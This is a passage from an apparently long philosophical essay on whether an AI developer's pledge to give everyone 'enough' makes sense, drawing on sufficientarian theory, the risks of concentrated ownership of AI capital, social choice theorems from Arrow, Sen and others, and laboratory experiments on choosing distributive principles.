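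Windfalls, meaning gains nobody has earned, illustrate the objection. Suppose the floor is 10, three people have 12 each and a fourth has 40, and 100 extra units turn up by luck. The four could have 25 more each, or the richest could take all 100. Everyone has enough either way, so someone who accepts the negative thesis has no reason of distributive justice to prefer the equal split. Most people would find that very hard to believe. Frankfurt could reply that whoever hands out the units should treat people impartially and not favour the richest without a reason, but that is already a requirement on how to distribute things above the floor.

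The profits from AI are only partly a windfall. Developers have taken risks and done difficult work, but they have also relied on the inherited knowledge that the AI Pledge emphasises. The objection applies to the share of the profits that comes from luck or inherited knowledge.

The negative thesis has the same difficulty with burdens. If the four people have to raise 6 units in tax, the three at 12 could pay 2 each and end up exactly at the floor, or the person at 40 could pay it all. Both plans leave everybody with enough, so the thesis gives no reason to prefer either. Since a floor costs money, even a provider that promises only a floor needs a view on who above it should pay.

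*How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly, 2007) reports Casal's conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them. Casal went further in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024), writing that the combination of the two theses faces "decisive objections" when applied within one generation. "Decisive" is a little strong, since some philosophers still defend the combination, but the windfall example is hard to answer without giving up part of the negative thesis.

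### Whether any value supports a threshold

In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall challenges the threshold itself. He asks for whom it is better to give a benefit to someone below the threshold than to give an equal benefit to someone above it, and he rejects each likely answer.

- **The giver.** Crisp's appeal to compassion might suggest that helping poor people makes the giver more virtuous. But if a poor man crosses the threshold by striking gold, the outcome improves although nobody has been virtuous.
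- **The recipient.** Suppose a spoonful of caviar would add the same amount to the welfare of a hungry homeless man as to that of a wealthy caviar lover. Sufficientarians would give it to the homeless man, but it is no better for him than it would be for the other man.
- **Everyone else.** Sufficientarians prefer two people at 21 and 22 to two people at 19 and 25, although the better-off person then has less and the total falls from 44 to 43.

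Segall infers that the threshold would need support from an impersonal value, one that can make an outcome better without making it better for anybody. Fairness may be one. He finds no impersonal value that would favour a threshold in particular. Ending poverty and strengthening democracy are worthwhile goals, but he thinks their value comes from something more basic, such as welfare or equality.

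Segall's argument also weakens a common objection to egalitarianism, that it can count making rich people poorer as an improvement even if nobody gains. He imagines Agnes, who has an even chance of being at 0 or at 11, when the threshold for having enough is 20. One treatment adds ten units if she is at 0, and the other adds ten if she is at 11. Each has an expected gain of five units, so neither is better for her. But only the second can take her past the threshold, so sufficientarians who give special weight to crossing it must prefer that treatment. They too rank one option above another when it is better for nobody, so they cannot consistently criticise egalitarians for doing so.

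A sufficientarian can answer that need is the missing value. A hungry woman's need for food is a strong reason to feed her, and that reason is gone once she has eaten. Casal defends the positive thesis in roughly this way, as protection against particular harms. This seems a good answer, but it explains only why one reason no longer applies above the threshold, and there could still be other reasons to share what is left.

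Segall also limits his argument to claims about which outcomes are better, not what people owe each other, so it does little to undermine a promised floor. A company that agrees to deliver 100 chairs has to deliver 100, even if nothing important distinguishes 100 from 99.

### Domination among comfortable people

Other critics care less about how much people have than about how they can treat each other. Relational egalitarians, such as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, want a society in which people live as equals, without some having to obey or flatter others. Suppose every household in a town has a good income, but one family owns all the houses, the newspaper and the only hospital. Tenants will hesitate to criticise the family, and a doctor who annoys it may have to leave town. The family dominates its neighbours even if it never threatens anyone, much as the kind employer has power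 over the well-fed servant who has no other support.

Defenders of sufficiency usually reply that inequality above the floor matters only for its effects. Frankfurt accepted that large gaps can damage democracy and that a society may then have good reason to reduce them, but he denied that the gaps are bad in themselves. This position is consistent, but it concedes more the more common the bad effects are.

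Deveaux reviews evidence that the harms of inequality are common and reach people who have enough. The Whitehall studies followed British civil servants, none of whom were poor. The first began in 1967 with more than 18,000 people and found that men in the lower grades had three times as much heart disease as men in the highest. Smoking, obesity and other lifestyle factors accounted for only about a third of the variation in deaths. Deveaux also cites a 2010 study of more than 40 wealthy countries, in which Karlsson and colleagues estimated that reducing British income inequality to the Danish level would be associated with a rise of 5 percentage points, from 46.9 per cent, in the share of people reporting very good health.

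The evidence linking inequality to poor health is less secure. Critics accused the epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett of choosing countries selectively when they linked inequality to shorter lives. Unequal countries may also have worse health just because more of their people are poor. The Whitehall studies avoid that problem, but they measured rank at work, and the researchers blamed stress and a lack of control over the job, so equal pay under the same managers might not have helped much. An economy in which AI did most of the work would remove many of these workplace hierarchies, though it could create others, such as between people who own the machines and people who don't.

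### Repairs to the view

One response to these objections is to raise the threshold. If everyone had a long and comfortable life, as in Crisp's suggestion of eighty high-quality years, most remaining differences in welfare would seem much less urgent. But a higher threshold does little about domination, since doubling every income in the town would not change who owns the hospital. A very high threshold is also harder to reach, and spending on people below it could become excessive in the way Knight describes.

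A better reply is to adopt the shift thesis instead of the negative thesis, as Shields does in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012). In *Reply to Critics*, Shields (2017) describes two ways in which reasons could change at the threshold. A reason may be satiable, like the need for food, and stop applying once a person has enough. Or one reason may weaken as people get more while another stays constant. If the first has a weight of 12 minus a person's level and the second always has a weight of 5, the first is stronger below level 7 and the second is stronger above it, so the threshold is level 7.

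On this view, fairness can still favour splitting the windfall equally, even though need no longer gives any of the four people a claim to it. Shields does not specify which principle should apply above the threshold, and he accepts that this makes his theory only part of an account of justice. Lasse Nielsen objects that other reasons could then outweigh the duty to bring people up to the threshold. Shields accepts that they sometimes could, because he does not believe that removing a tiny disadvantage is always more important than any other benefit. The shift thesis alone would not prevent other aims from overriding a developer's promise of a floor, so the developer needs separate reasons to treat that promise as firm.

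Shields also suggests that the reasons might change from global to national at the threshold. The whole world would share responsibility for getting everyone to the floor, but above it, people could owe more to their fellow citizens. For AI, this would require the United States to help fund a floor in Malawi but might let Americans keep most of the remaining gains.

Nielsen also has another defence of the negative thesis, that inequality above the threshold does not matter. He suspects that the enormous numbers in philosophers' examples mislead us, because one decent life may never be 95 times better than another. Shields replies that this misses the point, since the thesis implies that even a massive gap would not matter if it existed. Nielsen may still be right about welfare, because one person can enjoy only so much, but owning a million times as much property as someone else can give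 a person vastly more power.

A floor could instead include political standing. An abstract on PhilArchive describes such a principle from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who applies sufficiency to republican freedom, meaning freedom from anyone's arbitrary power. Under this principle, everyone would have enough protection to live without fear of the powerful. This answers the relational objection, but it also changes what a floor is, because a person's standing depends on what other people have.

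Influence shows why. Suppose, very roughly, that each person's influence is their share of all the money people spend on politics:

influence of person i = m(i) / (total of everyone's m).

If a hundred people each spend one unit, each has 1 per cent of the influence. If one of them raises their spending to 901, the other 99 fall to 0.1 per cent each, although they spend as much as before. A guarantee of at least 0.5 per cent for everyone would keep the biggest spender's share to 50.5 per cent or less. In general, guaranteeing a share q to each of n people limits the largest share to

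1 − (n − 1) × q.

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum of political influence also limits how much any one person can have. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers whether sufficientarians should accept an upper limit on wealth as well as a minimum. They have good reason to accept one if the floor includes political standing and money can buy influence. Limits on political spending might be enough without a limit on wealth, but only if the rich cannot get around them by buying newspapers or offering politicians jobs.

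### How concentrated ownership can weaken the floor

In today's economy, most people have some bargaining power because employers need their work. If AI did most of the work, they could lose that power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case that might follow, in which general AI concentrates the world economy and destroys democratic institutions. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, considers this outcome unlikely but possible.

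Political capture is one danger in his scenario. Owners of AI companies spend their new wealth on lobbying, political donations and the media. Job losses reduce income-tax revenue just when more people need support. The government has to replace that revenue by taxing companies and capital, so it makes a deal with the AI sector that gives the sector influence over what the government funds. Other countries have even less bargaining power, because an AI company can move its profits to a tax haven by charging its local branches for its intellectual property. The floor could then shrink through ordinary legal steps, such as a lower payment or stricter conditions.

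Large gaps can also make a fixed income buy less. Economists call goods positional when their value depends on how much one has compared with others. Housing in a good location is partly positional. If 300 households want the 100 homes near a hospital, and 100 of them are ten times richer than the rest, the rich households can outbid the others for every home. Even people who keep their homes may face higher rents. If competition from richer tenants raises the rent of someone with $40,000 a year from $12,000 to $30,000, the amount left for everything else falls from $28,000 to $10,000. Legal representation is also partly positional, since a competent lawyer may be enough against another competent lawyer but not against a team of fifty. Cheap AI legal advice would help a tenant, but a rich landlord could buy more of it. A provider could raise the payment as rents rise, but it could not give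 everyone a better lawyer than their opponent has.

The floor is still at risk because it depends on the continued goodwill of the people who own the capital. Epoch AI orders proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income.

| Arrangement | What ordinary people control |
|---|---|
| Gifts from the owners | nothing |
| Basic income | votes for politicians who can tax and regulate the owners |
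| Sovereign wealth fund | shares that the state owns and votes for them |
| Universal basic capital | shares of their own, with dividends and possibly votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | devices that can redirect, stop or destroy some of the machines |

The order is not strict, because a democratic fund that uses its votes actively could have more control over companies than millions of small shareholders who never vote. The kill switches are a thought experiment about replacing the strike. Their owners could switch off some machines, much as workers today can withhold their labour. Epoch AI acknowledges the obvious risk that somebody would destroy essential equipment.

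Supporters of more control argue that a basic income is unstable. Democracy and welfare states grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who could also organise and strike. Carvalho expects elites to lose their incentive to support a basic income once machines can replace such workers. Epoch AI replies that every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is not in demand, above all the elderly. Each taxpayer keeps paying because the others support a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats.

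The reply shows that collapse is not inevitable, but the comparison with pensions has limits. Pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. Their governments still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. The pension example therefore doesn't guarantee that the same arrangement would last where a few owners had most of the income and needed almost nobody else.

Epoch AI lists reasons why giving people capital may be better than giving them cash and letting them buy shares, even though cash might seem simpler. People may save too little, a state fund may invest more cheaply, and wide ownership also protects people who own nothing, because it prevents a few owners from becoming too powerful. The last reason matters most for a floor, because individual buyers would have little incentive to take it into account.

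Competition also affects how serious the danger is. If advanced AI became cheap to build and run, AI companies would have much less market power. Carvalho thought the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 had made this much more likely, though he expected it to reduce the risks, not remove them. He regards competition policy as a critical safeguard.

### Forty thousand dollars each and one owner

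Suppose world output has grown to $6,640 trillion a year, so that 5 per cent of it can pay everyone Bostrom and colleagues' $40,000 a year, and that this is enough to live well on at current prices. Suppose also that one firm, with a million owners, holds nearly all productive capital. If those owners receive the other 95 per cent of output, each gets about $6.3 billion a year, nearly 160,000 times the floor.

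| Position | Has the firm kept a promise of a floor? | Is anything wrong with the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | yes | not in itself, though its effects may be bad |
| Crisp | yes | not in itself, but sharing more is better if it adds to total welfare |
| Casal | yes | yes, because it also matters how people share what is above the floor |
| Segall | his argument does not address promises | a threshold gives no reason to ignore it |
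| Relational egalitarians | yes for income, no if the promise includes equal standing | yes, because one firm has power over everyone |
| Shields | yes | possibly, depending on which principles apply above the floor |

Crisp's view has more practical force than it may seem to. An extra $1,000 would probably do more for somebody with $40,000 than for somebody with $6.3 billion, so maximising total welfare would favour sharing much more of the money, unless doing so greatly reduced output. Frankfurt would also have to consider the effects of inequality, which are alarming. Halving the payments would save the firm's owners $166 trillion a year, so they would gain from any lobbying campaign that achieved this for less. The recipients would lose the same amount in total, but they would be harder to organise because there are 8.3 billion of them.

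The floor in the table is an income that people have this year. A floor of secure rights must also hold against standard threats, and one such threat is that the firm stops paying. If the firm pays by choice, everyone is like a servant whose employer happens to be kind, and the firm has not kept its promise even while the money arrives. Even if the chance that the owners change their minds were only 1 per cent each year, the chance that they would do so within 50 years would be about 40 per cent.

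A law requiring the payments would help only if governments and courts could enforce it against a firm that owns nearly everything. For that, the firm must not be able to choose the judges, buy the legislature or cut off the computers the government depends on. Whether the pledge is kept would then depend on political institutions as much as on income, and relational egalitarians would still have some objections, but fewer.

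A secure floor would not require equal wealth, however. If all output went to the owners of capital and half of it paid for maintaining and expanding the machines, $3,320 trillion would be left to distribute. With a tenth of the shares, the public would receive enough in dividends to cover $40,000 each, and the present owners could keep the other nine-tenths. But those owners could outvote the public and decide to pay no dividends. The floor would be secure only if the public's shares carried a right to dividends that the majority could not cancel, and a court was strong enough to enforce it.

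## Whether a floor needs a collective will

OpenAI's Charter states that the company owes its main duty to humanity. Someone acting for a single client can ask what the client wants, but humanity has about eight billion members who want different things. Economists have proved that a group can lack a coherent preference even when each member has one. If benefiting humanity meant doing what humanity wants, the pledge might have no definite meaning. A floor mostly avoids this problem, although somebody still has to decide what the floor is.

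### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose a developer can spend the gains from AI on cash payments, free clinics or cheap energy, and the choice affects three people. The table gives the level each person would reach. The floor is 10.

| Use of the gains | Elif | Femi | Grace | Floor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 30 | 10 | 20 | met |
| Clinics | 20 | 30 | 10 | met |
| Energy | 5 | 20 | 30 | not met |

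If everyone prefers whatever gives them most, cash beats clinics with the votes of Elif and Grace, clinics beat energy with those of Elif and Femi, and energy beats cash with those of Femi and Grace, each time by two to one. Majority voting therefore gives the group no clear ranking, even though each person has one. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

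The group could vote between two of the uses and then between the winner and the third, but the result would depend on which two it voted on first.

| First vote | Winner of the first vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| Cash against clinics | cash | energy |
| Clinics against energy | clinics | cash |
| Energy against cash | energy | clinics |

A developer that controlled the order of the votes could get any result it liked and truthfully announce that a majority had chosen it.

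In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible method of turning individual rankings into a ranking for the group, and set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains in detail. In words, they are:

1. The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
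3. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions when a group has more than two options. Majority voting fails the condition against cycles. A points system avoids cycles but fails the last condition. Suppose three voters rank four options, and an option gets four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to last place, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

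Many groups have coherent preferences, and a group whose members all agree certainly does, so the political scientist William Riker went too far in concluding that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The economist James Buchanan questioned Arrow's demand for a ranking, since there is no obvious reason why a group should have the consistent preferences of a single rational person. But anyone who promises to do what humanity wants treats humanity as such a person, and Arrow's theorem means that no acceptable method can guarantee an answer.

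### What the floor reading avoids

To find out which uses of the gains meet the floor, the developer only has to compare each person's level with 10. Either cash or clinics would keep the promise, but energy would break it because Elif would have 5. These results do not depend on any vote, so they hold even though the majority preferences form a cycle and two people out of three prefer energy to cash.

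In this example the floor also ends the cycle, but only because it excludes energy and leaves two options, of which a majority prefers cash to clinics. If energy gave Elif 12 instead of 5, all three uses would meet the floor and the majorities would still cycle. The developer would then need some other way to choose, but any of the three would keep its promise.

The change from 5 to 12 also shows why Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a floor. Elif ranks cash first, clinics second and energy third in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings cannot tell the cases apart. The floor reading can, because it compares how well off people are with a fixed line, which is information that Arrow left out.

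The floor reading also violates Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences. If everybody could have either 12 or 30, they would all prefer 30, but both outcomes keep the promise. Basili and colleagues treat this yes-or-no verdict as a ranking with only two classes, outcomes where everyone has enough and all others. This ranking can never cycle, but it is far too coarse to be a complete guide to what a society should do.

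### Comparing people at a single line

A floor does require some comparison between people. To judge that Elif lacks enough at 5 while Grace has enough at 10, one has to assume the scale means roughly the same thing for both. Arrow thought that comparing the utility of different people "has no meaning". If he was right, a floor defined by felt welfare would be meaningless too.

The comparison can be quite limited, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparing people's levels, comparing the sizes of their gains and losses, and comparing each person with a fixed zero point. A floor needs only the last, with the threshold as zero. The provider must know whether Femi and Grace are each above or below the line, but not which of them is better off or how much an extra unit would mean to each. A doctor can similarly tell that two patients are undernourished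 without knowing who suffers more.

Even this much information is enough to satisfy Arrow's other conditions. For example, a group could rank outcomes by how many people are at or above the line and settle ties by following Femi's preferences. She would not be a dictator in Arrow's sense, because an outcome she prefers would still rank lower if it left fewer people at or above the line. This proves that the conditions can be met, though few people would want Femi to settle every tie for humanity. Some of the rules for dealing with shortfalls need more information. To add up people's shortfalls, for instance, the provider has to compare their sizes.

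Comparing people with a line is easiest when the line is set in income or goods, which anyone can check, but even this comparison involves an assumption. Chambers and Ye acknowledge that their theory implicitly treats people with identical bundles of goods as equally well off, which is wrong for a disabled person with higher costs.

One might try to avoid the assumption by asking people whether they themselves have enough. These answers are grades, which contain more information than rankings, because a ranking doesn't show whether a voter considers both options terrible. If an odd number of people grade every option and the group ranks options by their middle grade, the method meets versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. Arrow accepted in a 2012 interview that asking voters for grades "changes the nature of voting".

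But the people who award the grades must mean the same thing by them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if people's standards for a grade can differ widely, grades provide no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. The underfed but contented labourer may say "enough" at a level where her employer would say "not nearly enough". A floor therefore needs a public standard for both of them.

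### Three conditions on the standard

Basili and colleagues worked out what such a standard has to be like. They consider rules that look at the levels of several goods each person has, such as nutrition and schooling, and give that person a grade of 1 for enough or 0 for not enough. They set aside trivial rules, which could never give everyone a 1 or could never give everyone a 0. They then proved that a rule is equivalent to a set of thresholds if and only if it meets three conditions:

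1. Having more of a good never lowers anyone's grade.
2. A person's grade does not depend on what other people have.
3. The standard is the same for everyone.

Together, the conditions imply a threshold, though none of them includes one. A person's grade depends only on their own goods, and the standard is the same for everyone, so a single list contains every combination of goods that counts as enough. If a combination is on the list, so is every combination with more of some good and no less of any other. Each good comes in a limited number of levels, so the list has smallest combinations, and these are the thresholds. A person has enough exactly when they have at least as much of every good as one of these combinations contains.

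Several standards proposed by philosophers fail one of the conditions. Frankfurt's contentment standard, for example, varies from person to person. Basili and colleagues also discuss a rule from Philippe Van Parijs, which gives a person a 0 if somebody else has at least as much of everything and more of something. Under this rule, my grade can fall because my neighbour's life improves.

A floor at half the median income has the same feature, and so does a guaranteed share of political influence. Such floors may still be worth promising, and a provider can check them without asking what humanity wants, because they depend on other people's incomes or influence and not on anyone's preferences. But an auditor would have to measure the whole distribution before knowing whether any one person had enough.

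### Voting on a number

The three conditions establish that a threshold exists but not where it should be, so somebody has to choose it. Basili and colleagues found few suggestions about who should, apart from Crisp's impartial spectator. Nicole Hassoun suggested guidance for a reasonable, free and caring person, which leaves open who that person is. Timmer proposed fair democratic procedures, and Basili and colleagues asked whether a suitable voting rule exists.

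People might try to manipulate the vote. In the points system above, the first voter can make A win by pretending that B is their last choice of the four. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any voting rule that has no dictator, works for all possible preferences, always produces a single winner and can choose among at least three options.

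The danger disappears if people's preferences are single-peaked: the options lie along a line, and each person has a favourite and likes the options less and less moving away from it in either direction. Suppose five people propose daily incomes of $3, $8, $20, $40 and $100 as the floor. The median proposal, $20, beats any lower amount because the people who proposed $20, $40 and $100 prefer it, and it beats any higher amount because the people who proposed $3, $8 and $20 do. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities never cycle when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line.

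Exaggerating does not help anyone. If the person who wants $100 asks for $1,000, the middle proposal is still $20. The person who wants $8 can change the result only by asking for more than $20, which would move it further from $8. Asking for $50, for example, would raise the middle proposal to $40.

Taking the average would be much worse. If all five people answered honestly, the average would be $34.20, but the person who wants $100 could raise it to $100 by asking for $429. Everyone would have a reason to name an extreme figure, and the result would mostly reflect who exaggerated most.

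### From one number to several goods

Basili and colleagues extended this result to standards that cover several goods. They proved that with an odd number of voters whose opinions are single-peaked, simple majority voting treats all voters alike and adopts any standard that everybody proposes. They also proved that under this rule no voter can get a standard they like better by misreporting their opinion.

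In effect, the voters decide for each combination of goods whether it is enough. Their decisions always form a consistent standard, because everyone who accepts one combination must also accept any combination that contains more. A majority therefore can't approve a modest diet and then reject a better one.

Defining single-peaked opinions about such standards requires a measure of how close two standards are. The natural measure is the number of combinations on which they disagree. Basili and colleagues instead describe it as the smallest distance between any threshold in one standard and any threshold in the other. This seems to be a slip, because two different standards that share a threshold would have a distance of zero. It does not undermine the result, which depends on the structure of the standards and holds with the natural measure.

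An even number of voters may have no single middle proposal. Basili and colleagues suggest choosing a president at random and giving that person two votes. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed adding a fixed ballot from an imaginary "phantom" voter. If four people propose $3, $8, $20 and $40, a phantom ballot at the World Bank's $8.30 line makes $8.30 the middle proposal. One phantom ballot would hardly matter among billions of voters, but many phantom ballots at a low figure could pull the floor down, so voters should know how many there are and who chose the figure.

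Voters could use the same method to set more than one level, such as a sufficiency threshold and a higher level above which people would be considered for heavier taxes.

### Where voting fails to settle the floor

Even when a floor is a single number, opinions about it are not always single-peaked. One voter might rank $3 first, $20 second and $40 last, to keep taxes low. Another might rank $20 first, then $40, then $3. A third might rank $40 first, because it could replace every existing benefit, but prefer $3 to $20, because governments would use a $20 payment as an excuse to abolish benefits that are worth more. The third ranking is reasonable, but it has two peaks. Majorities then prefer $3 to $20, $20 to $40, and $40 to $3, which is again a cycle.

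A floor with two parts causes a different problem. Suppose three people consider whether the floor should include an income, whether it should include health care, and whether it should include both.

| Voter | Include an income? | Include health care? | Include both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | yes | yes | yes |
| Jun | yes | no | no |
| Kemi | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each part while a majority rejects the floor that contains exactly those parts. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A developer could cite a majority for or against the two-part floor, depending on whether it asked voters about each part or about the whole floor.

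The voting rule that Basili and colleagues recommend would select the two-part floor here. All three voters agree that a person with an income and health care has enough, but only Jun thinks the income alone is enough, and only Kemi thinks health care alone is. By majority, then, a person needs both. But Jun and Kemi might each prefer no floor to one that includes a part they think unjustified, and the assumption of single-peaked opinions does not rule this out. The rule can therefore select a standard that is clear and safe from manipulation even though two of the three voters would prefer no floor.

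Other choices, such as the one between income, capabilities and secure rights, have no natural order, so voters have no middle option to settle on. The same is true of the rules for dealing with shortfalls. Basili and colleagues assume that the relevant goods are known before anyone votes on the thresholds. Majority votes among the three currencies could cycle, as they did for Elif, Femi and Grace. Somebody must also decide who votes. If only people in rich countries took part, the median proposal might be $40. A vote of everyone on Earth might produce a lower figure, or possibly a higher one, since more voters would expect to receive the money.

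### Rights against unanimous preferences

A floor made up of rights can conflict even with a preference that everyone shares. Sen (1970) proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, with a theorem that requires only minimal personal liberty. His example concerns two men, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
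| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide what he reads. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so respecting his liberty means ranking "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so respecting his liberty means ranking "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the three rankings form a cycle.

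Sen showed that no method of collective choice can at once handle all possible preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide between one pair of options. A developer that understood "benefit everyone" as following unanimous preferences could therefore violate a floor of personal rights. In Sen's example, it would take the book from Lewd and give it to Prude, even though Prude would much rather not read it.

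A common response is that the two men's preferences are meddlesome. Each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself, and a society could ignore preferences about other people's private lives. That seems right for books, but what counts as private is harder to decide when a neighbour's choices involve noise, smoke or the education of children. The men could also agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it, but somebody would have to check that Prude read the book at home. According to Zamora Bonilla, the philosopher Hun Chung found in 2019 that individual rights can still conflict with unanimous preferences under more sophisticated assumptions.

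Gibbard discovered that slightly stronger rights can conflict even with each other. For example, two neighbours may each paint their own house white or yellow. One wants the houses to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever colours the houses are now, one neighbour wants to repaint and has the right to. If having a right means that the group must rank outcomes as the right's holder wishes, the group's ranking is circular.

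### Nozick's reply

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Sen was wrong about how rights relate to collective choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and that collective choice is only among the options that remain. Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, so nothing is left for the two to decide together. Each neighbour paints his own house, and one will be disappointed, but neither had a right to have the houses match or differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick held that such rights exist before any social contract and limit what individuals, groups and governments may do.

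A floor can work the same way. The developer removes cheap energy from the list because it would leave Elif at 5. People may then choose between cash and clinics by any method they like. The floor does not have to come from their preferences or fit into a ranking of everything they might do.

But the rights Nozick defended would not produce a welfare floor. They are mainly rights against interference, and he compared taxing earnings to forced labour. Someone who wants to guarantee food or income can borrow his idea of limiting the options in advance, but has to defend rights he would have rejected.

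Rights to goods, unlike rights against interference, may also be impossible to satisfy all at once. People can always respect everyone's right against assault by refraining from it, but a bad harvest may leave too little food to satisfy everyone's right to it. If every available option leaves somebody below the floor, ruling out the options that violate it leaves nothing to choose from, so the provider needs a rule for shortfalls.

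### Disagreement about the floor itself

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a more basic objection to using rights as limits on collective choice. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argued that people disagree about rights as sincerely and reasonably as they do about other political questions. Before a right can limit what a group may choose, somebody has to decide whether people have it and what it requires. Waldron thought ordinary democratic voting was the fairest way to decide, because it gives each person's opinion equal weight.

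His argument applies to floors. Elif may believe that everyone has a right to $20 a day, while Femi believes that people have a right only to emergency food and shelter. Neither can settle this by saying that rights come before voting, because they disagree about which rights there are. If they vote on it, the cycles and the discursive dilemma may arise again.

A floor needs no collective will once its currency and level are definite, because whether Elif has reached it is then a question about Elif. Before that, the claim that it needs none is incomplete. An auditor can't check person by person whether "everyone will have enough" until someone specifies what counts as enough.

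A more modest answer is that choosing the floor takes a decision procedure, not a collective will. Parliaments fix the order of votes in advance, which lets them regularly pass laws even on questions where majorities might cycle. The resulting law may depend partly on that order, so describing it as what the people as a whole wanted would be misleading, but it can still be definite and binding. Citizens have a reason to accept it if the procedure was fair and they can change the law later.

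Waldron's objection still partly holds against this answer. People can also disagree about the procedure, and a vote on the voting rule would itself need a rule, so no procedure can be chosen entirely by procedures that everyone has already accepted. Every constitution has this problem, but that does not make all constitutions meaningless or equally unfair. A procedure in which one company picked the number and eight billion people had no say would be much harder to defend than a flawed vote.

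The disagreement is also limited. Under all five proposals in the earlier example, a person with $2 a day is below the floor and a person with $150 is above it. As long as anyone has less than $3, the promise is unfulfilled under any of them. Surveys and experiments would have to show whether real proposals start no lower than the extreme-poverty line. If they do, the 811 million people the World Bank counts below that line are below every proposed floor, and no vote is needed to establish that. Whether a person with between $3 and $100 is below the floor does depend on somebody's decision.

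A company can set the floor in its own promise, without a vote. If OpenAI guaranteed everyone on Earth $3 a day at 2021 prices, the promise would be definite even if humanity had never formed an opinion about it. But the figure would be OpenAI's idea of enough. People who thought the right amount was $20 a day could agree that the company had kept its word and still deny that it had given everyone enough.

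## Evidence on whether people agree about floors

A company can choose a floor on its own, but its promise is easier to justify if people with different values accept that floor. Researchers have tested this by asking small groups to choose rules for dividing income. Opinion polls also provide evidence, as does the 1948 UN vote that first gave everyone a right to an adequate standard of living.

### Choosing without knowing one's own place

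In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, so that nobody could design the rules to suit themselves. He thought they would choose to make the worst-off as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier used a similar test and concluded that they would maximise average well-being.

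Two political scientists, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, doubted that a philosopher could work out the answer alone, so they asked students. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, reported the first experiments. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, analysed 98 of them, each with five students, from universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students considered four principles:

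1. Maximise the lowest income.
2. Maximise the average income.
3. Maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which the group must specify.
4. Maximise the average while keeping the gap between the richest and the poorest below a limit, which the group must also specify.

A sample problem showed how the principles work. The figures are yearly household incomes in dollars, and the average here weights the five classes equally.

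| Distribution | Lowest class | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 13,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 32,000 | 21,600 |
| B | 13,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 | 28,000 | 20,000 |
| C | 14,000 | 16,000 | 21,000 | 24,000 | 31,000 | 21,200 |
| D | 15,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 18,200 |

Maximising the average selects A, and maximising the lowest income selects D. A guaranteed minimum of $14,000 rules out A and B, and selects C because it has a higher average than D. A limit of $15,000 on the gap leaves B and D, and selects B because it has the higher average.

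In the standard version, students had to pass a test on the principles and then chose among them four times for real money, at $1 for every $10,000 of income. After each choice, they drew a slip from a bag to learn their income class and what they would have received under the other principles. Each group of five then discussed, usually for about 25 minutes, which principle to adopt for a larger payment, and could propose principles of its own. If all five agreed in a secret ballot, the experimenters chose an income distribution that fitted the principle and randomly assigned each student a place in it. Otherwise, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

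Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 (78 per cent) chose a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose to maximise the average, seven to limit the gap, and one chose Rawls's principle. Of the 83 groups that had to be unanimous, 76 reached agreement. The seven failures were all in Poland, where the experimenters had inadvertently called for a vote after five minutes and stopped at the first deadlock.

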